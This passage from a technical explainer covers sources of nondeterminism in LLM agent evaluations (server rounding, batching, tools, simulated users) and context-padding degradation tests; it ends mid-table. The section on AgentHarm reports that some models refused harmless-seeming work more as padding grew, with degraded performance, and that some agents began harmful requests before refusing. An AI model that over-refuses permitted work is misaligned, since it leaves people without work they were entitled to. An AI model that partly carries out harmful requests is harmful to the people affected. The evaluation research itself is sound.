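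Setting the temperature to zero removes the random draw, because the software then always picks the most likely token (greedy decoding). Outputs can still vary, because the most likely token can change between identical requests.

### Rounding on the server

Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits and round after every addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. Many servers run language models in a 16-bit format called BF16, which keeps only two or three significant digits. The next number above 1 that BF16 can store is about 1.0078. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1.

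- Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043. Adding 1 gives 1.0043, which is just over halfway to 1.0078, so it rounds up to 1.0078.
- Adding 0.0016 to 1 first gives 1.0016, which rounds back to 1. Adding 0.0027 gives 1.0027, which also rounds back to 1.

A model adds up long lists of numbers for every token, and the order of the additions depends on how busy the server is. Servers process requests in batches, and their software divides the additions to keep the processors occupied. *CORUN* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two processors and requests that each need the sum of four numbers. If one request arrives alone, each processor adds one pair, giving (a + b) + (c + d). If four requests arrive together, each processor handles whole requests and adds from left to right, giving ((a + b) + c) + d. With the values 1, 0.0027, 0.0016 and 0.0027, rounding each sum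 to BF16 gives 1.0078 when adding in pairs and 1 when adding from left to right.

Results can vary because the batch size changes from one request to the next, depending on who else is using the server, which a customer can't control. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post by the AI company Thinking Machines, shows that the common explanation, that parallel processors finish in an unpredictable order, is mostly wrong. Repeating the same large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics processor (GPU) gave exactly the same result each time. A server that receives exactly the same batch also repeats its output.

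These small errors matter when two tokens have nearly equal probabilities. In one of Yuan and colleagues' examples, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. On a different hardware setup, the same model and prompt gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, so greedy decoding picked "have" instead of "know".

Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, measured how far such probabilities move, using 50 runs per prompt on several models and four types of processor. The variation was substantial for probabilities between about 0.1 and 0.9 and negligible near 0 or 1. The reason is the softmax function, which converts a model's raw score z for each token into a probability:

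pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) ÷ Σ exp(zⱼ)

If a model is choosing between two tokens with equal scores, each has a probability of 50%. A rounding error that raises one token's score by 0.1 raises its probability to 52.5%. If that token already leads by 5, the same error only raises its probability from 99.33% to 99.39%. Rounding therefore matters mainly when the model has close alternatives, such as two reasonable ways to start a search.

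It is unclear whether identical runs vary more on a busy server, where batches are larger, than on a quiet one. Fu and colleagues tested batches of 2 to 16 requests and found more variation in the larger ones, while Yuan and colleagues tested batches of 8 to 32 and found more in the smaller ones.

Thinking Machines asked a large Qwen model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different responses. All 1,000 runs were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

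Scores can change too. Yuan and colleagues tested four small models at temperature zero in 12 hardware setups. On 30 competition math problems, the accuracy of one reasoning model had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the setups. For the two models that don't write out long reasoning, the standard deviation was below 2 points. On a larger set of math problems, over 90% of the reasoning model's responses differed between setups in BF16, but only 2.2% did in FP32, a 32-bit format. FP32 roughly doubles the memory and time needed.

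### Batch-invariant computation and its cost

A server is batch-invariant if a request's output does not depend on which other requests the server processes with it. Servers usually achieve this by splitting every sum the same way, whatever the batch size. In the four-number example, the server would always add in pairs, even when handling whole requests would be faster.

With this method, all 1,000 of Thinking Machines' responses were identical, but generating them took longer. A batch of 1,000 short requests to a smaller model took 55 seconds instead of 26, or 42 seconds after the company improved one component. Zhao and colleagues measured drops of up to 74% in a server's throughput, the number of tokens it generates per second.

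CoRun, the paper's own system, tries to recover most of that speed. Most standard routines give a request the same result anywhere in a batch as long as the batch size stays the same, so CoRun keeps the fast routines and fixes the size. It processes each prompt alone, then generates the responses in batches of exactly 256, filling any empty places with dummy requests. A few routines give results that also depend on a request's position in the batch, and CoRun replaces or restricts those.

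CoRun's throughput was 15% to 324% higher than that of batch-invariant computation on three large models. To check its outputs, Zhao and colleagues ran 32 prompts per model, first alone and then together, and every output matched. This was a short test, because the responses were at most eight tokens long and the Feynman responses agreed for 102 tokens before diverging. But the recorded token probabilities also matched exactly, so there was no sign of hidden rounding differences.

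The dummy requests waste computation when the server has few real requests. With one active request and more than 64 places to fill, CoRun was slower than batch-invariant computation. CoRun suits a tester who runs hundreds of agents at once better than a company serving a few customers at a time.

CoRun's guarantee also covers only one hardware and software setup. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) addresses differences between types of GPU with a system that fixes the order of additions in a model's main matrix calculations. Those calculations gave identical results on three types of NVIDIA GPU. All of these methods require control of the server, so they help a tester using a hosted model only if the provider adopts them.

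### Tools and environment

The same tool call can return different results on different runs. *Grounded Scaling* (2026) points out that web pages and service responses change between runs of common agent benchmarks. Live websites also vary because of personalization, rate limits and experiments that show different pages to different visitors. The testing software can add variation too, because a slow response may trigger a timeout on one run and arrive in time on the next. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) lists timeouts and retry rules among the sources of variation that evaluations usually don't measure.

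The computer that runs the agent's commands can also affect results. When Anthropic enforced strict memory limits on Terminal-Bench 2.0, infrastructure errors affected 5.8% of tasks, compared with 0.5% without limits. On one statistics task, some models began by installing a large set of data-science packages and ran out of memory before writing any code. Anthropic also noticed that pass rates changed with the time of day, possibly because of network traffic, but did not measure this formally.

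A benchmark can change over months even if nobody edits it, because its tasks may download software that other people maintain. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Linderman and Re) identifies this drift as one source of defects in agent benchmarks, and reports defects of some kind in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. For version 4.0, Terminal-Bench's developers reduced another source of noise by setting time, memory and processor limits generous enough not to affect the scores.

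A tester can remove most of this variation by running local copies of the tools. *SaaS-Bench* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) self-hosts 23 business applications and locks their software versions, settings, data and start-up scripts. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* uses ten simulated tools that always return the same output for the same input, so any variation has to come from the model.

### Simulated users

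A simulated user is usually a language model, so sampling and rounding affect its messages too. A simulated hotel customer might give the booking reference in the first message of one run and wait for the agent to ask for it in the next run.

In *UserProxyBench*, Jain and Sandhu (2026) tested how much an agent's score depends on the model playing the user. They kept GPT-5.5 as the agent on 375 customer-service tasks and tried seven models as the user. The agent's average score ranged from 64.4% to 79.6%. The user models' most common fault was giving information before the agent asked for it, despite instructions to wait. This barely changed the success rate, but in successful runs the agent made about one fewer tool call on average, so a tester who checked only the end state would miss that the agent had done an easier task.

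In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), replacing Claude Sonnet 3.7 with Sonnet 4.5 as the user model changed the same agent's success rate by nearly 9 points. Switching user models is a bigger change than rerunning the same one, so the variation between identical runs is probably smaller. But a tester could easily mistake a 9-point change for the effect of the stress, so the user model must stay fixed between a baseline and a stress test.

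### Silent model updates

A provider can change the model behind a name without telling its customers. Fu and colleagues describe earlier research that compares a service's outputs over time to detect whether the provider has switched to a cheaper or less precise version. Outputs vary even when the model stays the same, so one changed answer is weak evidence of a switch. The tester has to send the same prompts many times and compare how often each answer appears.

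A simpler precaution is to alternate baseline and stressed runs instead of finishing all the baseline runs first. An unannounced model update will then affect both conditions about equally. If a provider offers dated versions of a model, the tester should also request one by its full name.

### How one token becomes a different trajectory

A model calculates each token from all the text before it, so one different token changes the probabilities of every later token. Two runs that differ this way may soon reach the same conclusion when the model is writing a single answer, but in an agent loop the difference can lead to a different tool call. That call returns a different result, and the model then works from different information.

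Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, traced one such case. The task was to add a feature to the Paginator class in Django, a web framework. Two runs of the same model at temperature zero were identical for 93 tokens. At the 94th, one agent began a sentence about searching for the Paginator class. It then searched a single file, which it correctly assumed was the right one, but inserted the new code in the wrong place and broke the program. The other agent began a sentence about checking the Django source code, then searched the whole directory, read more of the code and completed the task.

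Identical runs often diverge at the start. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* found that Llama 3.1's runs took different actions by the second step on 50.5% of questions, compared with 4% to 6% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. Llama was right on 71.7% of the questions where its runs diverged early and 85.8% of those where they diverged later. In three of the four conditions in *Same Patient, Different Order*, the clinical agents' runs typically already differed at the first action. Shortening a task may therefore do little to make its runs agree.

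### 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified

Bjarnason and colleagues at KTH Royal Institute of Technology carried out the largest of these studies of agents. They used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues in which automated tests decide whether the agent's fix works. They tested three models with two scaffolds, both at the temperature each developer recommends and at zero. They ran each of these 12 configurations on the whole benchmark ten times, producing 60,000 trajectories.

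Qwen3-32B is a general model, and DeepSWE-preview is a version of it trained further for coding agents. Devstral-2 is a larger coding model. The researchers wrote the simpler scaffold, nano-agent, so none of the models could have been trained on it. DeepSWE-preview was trained on the other scaffold, R2E-Gym. The table gives the average percentage of tasks solved and the standard deviation over the ten runs.

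| Model | Scaffold | Recommended temperature | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | nano-agent | 16.4 ± 0.7 | 16.4 ± 1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | R2E-Gym | 23.9 ± 1.4 | 22.3 ± 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview | nano-agent | 31.4 ± 1.0 | 20.4 ± 1.0 |
| DeepSWE-preview | R2E-Gym | 34.4 ± 1.5 | 19.2 ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2 | nano-agent | 63.5 ± 1.1 | 63.8 ± 1.6 |
| Devstral-2 | R2E-Gym | 34.9 ± 1.5 | 35.4 ± 1.7 |

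The best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the configuration. A developer who ran a benchmark once before a change and once after it could therefore see a gain of 2 or 3 points when nothing had improved. Scores on smaller benchmarks vary more. With 50 similar tasks instead of 500, a standard deviation of 1.5 points would grow to about 4.7.

The study also estimates how many runs a comparison needs. If σ is the standard deviation between runs and Δ is the difference to detect, the number of runs for each agent is

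n ≥ 2 × (2.8 × σ ÷ Δ)²

for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. With σ at 1.5 points, a 2-point difference takes 9 runs and a 1-point difference takes 36.

Temperature zero did not reduce the spread in any configuration. Bjarnason and colleagues note that the spread sometimes increased, but ten runs are too few to establish that. Retries still helped at temperature zero, which they could not do if the runs were identical. Devstral-2 with R2E-Gym solved 24.9 percentage points more of the tasks with five attempts than with one.

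Setting the temperature to zero delayed the first difference between runs. With nano-agent, the median position of the first differing token moved from 5 to 56 for DeepSWE-preview and from 9 to 32 for Qwen3-32B. Positions 56 and 32 are still so early that the agent had probably not yet received a tool result, so rounding on the server is a likelier cause than the environment.

Lowering the temperature also made DeepSWE-preview much worse. It lost 11.0 points with nano-agent and 15.2 with R2E-Gym, where it fell below the model it was built from. Devstral-2 showed no significant difference. Bjarnason and colleagues conclude that randomness helps DeepSWE-preview explore solutions. Another possible explanation, which they did not test, is that greedy decoding makes it repeat failed steps. A tester who set the temperature to zero to get repeatable results would have measured a weaker agent than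 the one its developers recommend.

### What a tester can control

| Source of variation | Can the tester remove it? | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | Yes, if the model allows temperature zero | Temperature and other sampling settings |
| Rounding on the server | Only on the tester's own servers | Hardware, number format and server software, or the provider |
| Tools and environment | Mostly, with local copies; not with live services | Software versions, resource limits and all tool results |
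| Simulated user | Yes, with a fixed script | User model, its instructions and all messages |
| Model updates | Yes, with downloaded weights; not with a hosted model | Full model name and the time of each run |

A fixed script for the user only works if the agent asks the questions the script's writer expected, so most testers will have to accept some variation in what the user says.

Removing variation helps a tester find a fault, because the tester can repeat a failed run exactly and change one thing at a time. It is less useful for predicting how an agent will perform for customers, who will encounter the variation the tester removed. To predict that, the tester should keep the settings the company will use and run each task many times. For model evaluations, Yuan and colleagues similarly recommend averaging many runs with random sampling and reporting error bars, or using FP32 if only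 one greedy run is possible.

### Why a deterministic agent can still be fragile

Suppose a tester removes every source of variation and the hotel agent passes 20 runs out of 20. Its measured pass^20 is 1, but the 20 runs are copies of a single result. If the next customer writes "a quiet room, please" instead of "a quiet room", the model may follow a different trajectory. If that trajectory fails, it will fail every time a customer uses those words.

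Very small changes to the input can change the output. Cooper and colleagues noticed that the standard prompt template for Llama 3.2 inserts the current date. When their tests ran past midnight, up to 37.6% of prompts produced different outputs where they would otherwise have matched. In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026), groups of identical models had different conversations at temperature zero, partly because each run gave the agents new names and identifiers. A new ticket number or timestamp could affect the hotel agent in the same way.

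*AgentDiff* (2026) found that, on grade-school math problems, changing a prompt's meaning affected more of the later steps than changing its appearance did. It found no clear difference on harder math problems or on HotpotQA. A tester with a deterministic agent should therefore run each task once in each of 20 wordings, including some that differ only in punctuation or layout, instead of 20 times in the same wording.

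## Padding the context: how the test is built and how agents respond

A context-padding test adds text to an agent's input but leaves the task and its correct result unchanged. Deployed agents rarely see a request on its own. When the quiet-room request arrives, the conversation may already contain a long complaint about an earlier stay, or the lookup tool may return every booking the customer has made. At about 2,000 tokens per record, fifty old bookings add 100,000 tokens. The tester runs the task without the added text, then with increasing amounts of it, and checks each time whether the agent leaves the records in the correct state.

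### Amount and kind

The padding should extend the input to the longest length the agent will receive in service, which can be very long. In *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (2026), one coding model averaged 8 million tokens and 154 turns per problem on SWE-rebench, a set of software issues. That total probably counts the conversation again each time the scaffold resends it, in which case the average request held about 50,000 tokens. Models split the same text into tokens differently, so the tester should count the padding with the tested model's tokenizer.

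Each kind of padding imitates something different and changes something besides the length.

| Padding | What it imitates | What else it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Random tokens | Little in real use, except damaged or encoded data | The input no longer resembles normal text |
| Unrelated prose | A long document or conversation about something else | Little, but the agent can easily tell it from the task |
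| Related prose | Manuals and search results on the same subject | It may contain hints or competing facts |
| Other tasks | A session with many earlier requests | It adds instructions that the agent might follow |
| Old records and tool results | A full database or a long log | It may contain records that resemble the right one |

Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) built the first four kinds of padding in *When Refusals Fail*. They drew random tokens from an OpenAI tokenizer and gave every model the same string. The unrelated prose was fiction in five genres, about 4 million words per genre. For related prose, they used Wikipedia articles and textbooks on subjects close to the task's category.

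The fourth kind of padding consisted of task descriptions from the same benchmark, under a line telling the agent to complete only the main task. If an agent does worse with this padding, it might have followed one of the other instructions or refused because some of the other tasks were harmful, so the extra length may not be the reason.

### Position and timing

Padding before the task imitates earlier conversation, while padding after it imitates a long email thread that a customer pastes in after making a request, which leaves a large gap between the request and the agent's first action. Testers can also vary the position more finely. *LongGuard* (2026), a study of models that screen text for unsafe content, put 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the padding before the relevant passage.

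A third option is to insert the padding partway through a task. *Evaluating Long-Context Reasoning in LLM-Based WebAgents* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) splits web tasks into two dependent parts, such as finding hotels near an airport and then restaurants near "that airport", and inserts records of unrelated web tasks between them. At 150,000 tokens, success fell from 46.2% to 21.2% for o4-mini and from 44.4% to 2.7% for GPT-4.1.

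Length may explain only part of that drop. The padded runs resumed on the website of the last inserted task, so the agent had to navigate back to the original site, and GPT-4.1 failed to do so in 72% of them. Runs without padding did not require this step. A better baseline would move the agent to another website without adding any text.

Padding can also build up through the agent's own tool calls. In *LOCA-bench* (Zeng, Huang and He, 2026), the prompt stays the same while the inboxes, spreadsheets and databases the agent can read grow from 8,000 to 256,000 tokens. This is closer to real use, but the tester no longer controls how much the agent reads. For most models, the number of tool calls stopped rising once the environment passed 96,000 tokens, although there was more to look through. LOCA-bench also changes the task as well as the length, because a larger environment can mean more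 work. If a simulated university has more courses, for example, the agent has more exams to enter in its spreadsheet.

### Checking what the agent receives

Padding must not contain the answer or an instruction, unless the test is about following the right instruction. Chung and colleagues used a language model to identify inserted tasks that the second half of the real task could plausibly refer to, and left those out. *LongGuard* divided Wikipedia articles into chunks of at most 2,048 characters and discarded any chunk that one of its screening models marked as unsafe. For the hotel task, a text search can find stray copies of the customer's name or booking reference. If the task is to find a fact, the tester can also delete the real source and keep the padding. An agent that still succeeds must have found the fact in the padding or already known it. Padding that contradicts the task belongs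 in a separate test of conflicting inputs.

The padding also has to reach the model. *You don't need long context* (2026) distinguishes a long input from a long context, because a scaffold can leave a large file on disk and let the model read only selected parts. Scaffolds may also cut text that doesn't fit. If a scaffold silently removes half of the padding, the agent will look robust to text it never received. The agent will look fragile if the scaffold removes the task. Zeng and colleagues state that they keep the most recent tokens. Applied literally, this rule discards the start of the conversation first, including the task description.

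*Context Has a Price* (2026) shows how to check. In one experiment, a program between the scaffold and the model server recorded every request and counted its tokens exactly as sent. With a hosted model, the tester can compare that count with the provider's reported input tokens.

Many scaffolds now summarize old text when the context window fills up, which developers call compaction. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, warn that agents can silently lose instructions this way. In their experiments, starting compaction earlier made no measurable difference to two models with windows of 1 million tokens, but GPT-5.3-Codex, which had the smallest window, did worse on the PaperBench benchmark. Testers should record whether compaction was on, because a padding test measures how the model handles the text itself only when compaction is off.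 With compaction on, the test measures the whole product.

Long requests can also fail before the model produces any answer. In *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026), the share of failed calls to a Claude model rose from 11.7% at about 9,000 tokens to 35.4% at 20,000 and 59.6% at 35,000. The study left failed calls out of its accuracy figures, which makes sense for studying the model, but a customer would experience each one as a failure. If 35.4% of calls fail and an agent is right on 90% of the rest, it is right on only 58% of all requests.

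### Four models with up to 200,000 tokens of padding

*When Refusals Fail* used AgentHarm, a benchmark that gives agents simulated tools and sends them both harmless requests and harmful ones, such as spreading disinformation. Its public test set has 44 basic tasks. Hadeliya and colleagues used the easiest version of each, which includes step-by-step instructions and the name of the first tool to call, so that failures would more likely come from the padding than from task difficulty. The scoring gives partial credit, so a score of 80% doesn't mean the agent completed 80% of the tasks.

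The study compared padding lengths from 1,000 to 200,000 tokens. The table shows its results for random tokens placed after the task. The models date from 2025, and newer ones have replaced them.

| Model | Context window | Score on harmless tasks | Refusals of harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | 1M | Fell from about 80% to 40% at 200K | Rose from about 5% to 40% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 2M | Fell sharply between 50K and 100K, to zero at 200K | Fell from about 80% |
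| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 128K | Fell by about 10 points | Dipped slightly up to 50K, then jumped near the window's limit |
| GPT-5 | 400K | Stable up to 10K; not tested further | Very high throughout |

Hadeliya and colleagues describe the DeepSeek result as a loss at 200,000 tokens, but the model's window holds only 128,000. According to the appendix, padding stopped at a model's maximum window if that was below 200,000 tokens, and the researchers recounted DeepSeek's random padding with its own tokenizer and adjusted the plots. The longest DeepSeek runs therefore probably had less than 128,000 tokens of padding, because the instructions, tool definitions and tool results had to fit in the window too. DeepSeek still did much better than Grok, which had collapsed by 100,000 tokens, but the study doesn't show whether it would have done better than GPT-4.1-nano at 200,000.

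GPT-5 has a listed window of 400,000 tokens, but it couldn't handle 200,000 tokens of padding in this setup, so the researchers stopped at 150,000. They ended its harmless tests at 10,000 tokens because the early results were stable and longer runs were expensive, so the study provides almost no evidence about how padding affects GPT-5's ability to do ordinary tasks.

The researchers compared four kinds of padding on harmful tasks. GPT-4.1-nano scored highest with unrelated fiction, followed by related prose, random tokens and other tasks. Using only random tokens would have overstated the damage from ordinary documents, which is a reason to test other kinds of padding too. Grok's scores showed no clear order, and they converged across all four kinds between 50,000 and 100,000 tokens. Both models' scores declined more slowly when the padding came before the task. Hadeliya and colleagues suggest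 that models see few training examples where an instruction is so far from the action it calls for. This explanation fits the results, but they did not test it.

### Why refusal rates are hard to interpret

Grok's refusal rate fell sharply at 200,000 tokens, but the study gives inconsistent figures. Its abstract reports a fall from about 80% to about 10%, while its results section reports that the rate halved, which would leave it near 40%. Grok also scored zero on harmless tasks at that length, so it had probably lost the ability to carry out harmful ones too, which would make the low refusal rate less dangerous.

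A model can refuse more often without showing better judgment. At first, GPT-4.1-nano refused more often as the padding grew, but its score on harmless tasks halved over the same range. At 800,000 tokens it refused less often than at 200,000 and performed even worse. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of the refusals. Testers should therefore report refusals together with scores on both harmful and harmless tasks.

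A small share of refusals came after the agent had made at least one tool call, and this share grew with longer padding, especially for Grok. An agent that searches for someone's private details and then refuses to publish them has already carried out part of the request.

More natural padding can have a different effect. In *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents*, Sun, Liu and Weng (2026) had agents complete up to 20 ordinary tasks before a harmful request. All seven models behaved safely more often after 20 tasks than after none, by 9 to 52 percentage points. For Llama 3.1 8B, the rate rose from 5.7% to 57.8%. On AgentHarm, the average gain was 23 points. But when they replaced both the earlier requests and the agent's responses with random text, whether safety rose or fell depended on the model. The safety rate rose from 53% to 77% for Qwen3.5-9B and fell from 59% to 57% for Qwen3-30B.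 A refusal rate measured with random padding may therefore poorly predict how an agent behaves late in a real session.

### AgentLongBench and long agent histories

The text that agents accumulate consists largely of tool results, which don't look much like prose. *AgentLongBench* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) generates long histories with a guessing game. In each round, a simulated agent searches a list of Pokémon characters, guesses the hidden one and receives feedback on which attributes of its guess match. The benchmark cuts each history to a set length in whole rounds, so no tool call is separated from its result.

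The model under test then answers a question about the history, such as whether a character appears in the search results of two particular rounds, or which character is hidden. The benchmark has 800 questions at each length. Its data extend to 4 million tokens, and the published model results run from 32,000 to 2 million. Because the model reads a finished record and takes no actions, the benchmark measures how well it uses a long agent history, not whether it would act correctly after one.

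These models are also from 2025 or earlier. Grok 4.1 still scored above 50% at 2 million tokens. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1 declined markedly beyond 256,000 tokens, falling below 40% and 30% respectively at 1 million. The open-weight models, which anyone can download, answered almost nothing correctly at 1 million. Grok 4.1's result and Grok 4 Fast's zero at 200,000 tokens come from different models and different tasks, so neither number is a general limit for Grok.

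Fang and colleagues also varied how the text was arranged. In one format, the search tool returned short lists, so a history of a given length could contain hundreds of rounds. In the other, it returned long, unfiltered lists over fewer rounds. GPT-4.1's accuracy at 128,000 tokens varied widely with the format and the question:

| Question about | Many rounds, short results | Fewer rounds, long results |
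|---|---|---|
| The game's feedback | 47.3% | 68.2% |
| The search results | 36.0% | 25.3% |

Long lists reduced accuracy when the model had to search them but did little harm when it could skip them. Fang and colleagues attribute this to the number of tokens a model has to search through to gather the evidence for an answer, which ranged from 536 in the most accurate case to 11,440 in the least accurate. The explanation is plausible, but it rests on four averages, and the questions also differed in other ways. A tester should at least record how the padding was arranged, since 100,000 tokens in one tool result can affect an agent differently from the same amount spread over a hundred turns.

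The benchmark also shows how prior knowledge can make a model look better at using context. At shorter lengths, GPT-4.1 identified the hidden character about 30% to 40% of the time. When Fang and colleagues replaced all names and attributes with codes such as "Item_84", nearly every model's success rate on this task fell to almost zero. Some of the earlier success apparently came from knowing about Pokémon. The hotel task avoids this problem by using invented customers and booking references.

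### Drawing a degradation curve

A degradation curve plots the success rate against the amount of padding. The tester runs the tasks without padding for a baseline, then repeats them at lengths that double each time, such as 8,000, 16,000 and 32,000 tokens. Doubling covers a wide range with few tests, and the tester can add lengths where the curve falls most steeply. Each point needs repeated runs and an error bar.

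Two curves are easier to compare at the length where each agent has lost a chosen share of its baseline accuracy. Suppose the baseline is A₀ and the tester wants to know where the agent retains a share q of it. If the success rate is A₁ at length L₁, just above the target, and A₂ at length L₂, just below it, a straight line between the two points gives

L = L₁ + (L₂ − L₁) × (A₁ − qA₀) ÷ (A₁ − A₂)

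LOCA-bench's published results are detailed enough to apply this formula. Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in 96.0% of runs at 8,000 tokens, so half of its baseline is 48.0%. It scored 65.3% at 64,000 tokens and 45.3% at 96,000, so the formula puts the drop to 48.0% at about 92,000 tokens (64 + 32 × 17.3 ÷ 20.0, in thousands). The table shows the same calculation for all seven models, which are now old. The baseline is 8,000 tokens because LOCA-bench has no shorter setting.

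| Model | Context window | Success at 8K | Success at 256K | Retains 80% up to | Retains 50% up to | 50% point as share of window |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 200K | 96.0% | 14.7% | 44K | 92K | 46% |
| GPT-5.2 | 400K | 72.0% | 21.3% | 42K | 148K | 37% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1,050K | 64.0% | 17.3% | 22K | 96K | 9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 130K | 78.7% | 6.7% | 31K | 70K | 54% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 200K | 69.3% | 5.3% | 22K | 50K | 25% |
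| GLM-4.7 | 200K | 76.0% | 5.3% | 21K | 42K | 21% |
| Kimi K2 | 260K | 74.7% | 2.7% | 14K | 35K | 14% |

These lengths are approximate. Each success rate comes from 75 runs (five versions of each of 15 tasks), so its standard error is about 6 percentage points when the rate is near 50%. An error of that size would move the length at which Claude succeeds half the time by about 10,000 tokens. The lengths count only the text available in the environment, and the agent's reasoning and repeated tool calls take up additional space.

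The choice of q can change the ranking. Claude and GPT-5.2 retain 80% of their baselines up to almost the same length, but GPT-5.2 retains 50% up to a much greater length. Claude still has the higher success rate up to 96,000 tokens because its baseline is much higher.

### Gradual decline and sudden drops

If success declines gradually, an operator can choose how much accuracy to give up for a longer context. A sudden drop, like Grok 4 Fast's between 50,000 and 100,000 tokens, calls for a firm limit well below it. Finding the drop requires tests on both sides. Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, gives an example using the number of steps in a task. Qwen2.5-72B succeeded every time with 2 or 4 steps and 87% of the time with 8, but only 13% of the time with 16. A test that stopped at 4 steps would have found no problem. (Mittal also has a condition called "padded", but it puts all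 of a task's operations in one message and adds no filler.)

A smooth average can also hide sudden drops. Suppose an agent reliably passes each of ten tasks up to a certain context length and always fails beyond it, and that this length differs by task. The average then declines in small steps, even though every task has a sharp limit. Plotting each task separately would show these limits, and an operator could then set a context limit for each kind of request.

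### Why the advertised window is a poor guide

Gemini 3 Flash has by far the largest context window in the LOCA-bench results, five times the size of Claude Opus 4.5's, but both models lose half of their baseline accuracy at about the same length. A provider can increase the advertised window without showing that the model uses the extra text well. The developer's report on *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) says that training included a stage at 256,000 tokens, but that the model's test scores, measured at up to 128,000, don't establish performance at the longer length. *Staying on Task* (2026) similarly concludes that nominal capacity can hide failures caused by input format, the difficulty of each step and context length.

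### Padding results for newer models

*GraphNIAH* (Tran and Saparov, 2026) tested two more recent models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, on inputs of up to 922,000 tokens. The models read descriptions of scientific papers and their references, mixed with padding, and answered questions such as whether a chain of citations connects two papers. Gemini's accuracy was 71% at 200,000 tokens, 64% at 500,000 and 60% at 922,000. GPT-5.6 Luna's stayed between 38% and 44%. None of these changes was statistically significant.

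The kind of padding didn't make a reliable difference either. Tran and Saparov compared computer code, essays, books, Wikipedia passages and unrelated networks of papers on these two models and a Qwen model. Gemini's accuracy ranged from 72% to 88%, but no two kinds differed significantly after a correction for the number of comparisons.

These results suggest that newer models can use much longer inputs without collapsing, but their performance may still drop substantially. With at most 100 questions at each length, the 95% margin of error on Gemini's 11-point decline is at least 13 points, so the true change could range from no loss to a loss of more than 20 points. The test also could not detect losses below 200,000 tokens, its shortest input, which is longer than the 50% point of every model in the LOCA-bench table. The models had no tools to call and no records to change. Running the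 hotel task with no padding, and then with 10,000 to 900,000 tokens of old bookings, would test both shorter inputs and tool use.

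## Whether length, distraction or the number of steps causes the decline

A degradation curve shows how much an agent's performance falls as its input grows, but not why. In a real session, a longer context usually also contains more text that resembles the relevant record, and the agent has usually taken more steps. The remedy depends on the cause. Having the scaffold cut old text may help if length is the problem, but it does harm if the agent still needs that text.

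Suppose the hotel agent fails after the scaffold adds fifty old bookings to its input. The failure has several possible explanations, and each needs a different test. The agent may not have found the current booking, or the old ones may have distracted it. The length of the input alone may have impaired its reasoning. Or the agent may have taken more steps because of the extra material and made a mistake in one of them.

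| Explanation | Test on the hotel task | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Failure to find the text | Ask the model to copy out the current booking from the long input | It fails the task mainly where it also fails to copy the record |
| Distraction | Swap unrelated text for the same number of tokens of similar bookings | Success falls although the length is the same |
| Length itself | Add unrelated text and keep the booking and the steps the same | Success falls although the model can still copy the record |
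| Accumulated errors | Ask for eight dependent changes instead of one, at the same total length | Success falls although the length is the same |

Early work focused on position and input length. *Lost in the Middle* (2024) found that models make less use of information in the middle of a long input, and *Same Task, More Tokens* (2024) found that adding padding to an unchanged task makes models reason worse.

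Comparing naturally short texts with naturally long ones doesn't show whether length, distraction or the number of steps causes the decline. *Intelligence Degradation in Long-Context LLMs* (Wang, Min and Zou, 2026) makes this comparison with one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, and argues that leaving the texts unaltered gives stronger evidence about length. The model's score on reading questions fell from about 0.56 to 0.30 as inputs went from 40% to 50% of its context window. But the longer inputs were different stories with different questions, which may have been harder regardless of length.

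### Failures despite finding the evidence

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, tested whether models fail even when they can find everything they need. They split short problems into evidence and a question, then inserted up to 30,000 tokens between the two. The problems covered school math, multiple-choice questions, programming and a simple sum of three out of 50 listed variables. In a separate request, they asked the model to copy out the evidence and the question, and counted any difference from the original as a failure.

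Llama 3.1 8B copied 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems perfectly at 30,000 tokens with essays as filler, about as many as it copied without filler. Its accuracy in solving the problems still fell by 24.2 percentage points. Failure to find the text can't explain most of that loss, although a model that can copy a passage on request may still overlook part of it while solving a problem.

The essays might have distracted the models, so the researchers replaced them with spaces. Accuracy at 30,000 tokens still fell by at least 7 points on every task for both Llama and Mistral 7B. The largest losses were 48 points for Llama on adding variables and 30 points for Mistral on school math. In one example with 25,000 spaces, a model correctly worked out that x₂ equals 100 and then wrote that it did not have the value of x₂.

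The distance between the evidence and the question might also matter, so Du and colleagues moved the spaces to the start of the input, which put the evidence immediately before the question. Llama still lost up to 20 points and Mistral up to 17.

Their last test removed the distraction altogether by masking the filler so that the model could not attend to it. The evidence and the question kept the same positions as in a long input. The table shows accuracy without filler and with 30,000 masked tokens.

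| Task | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
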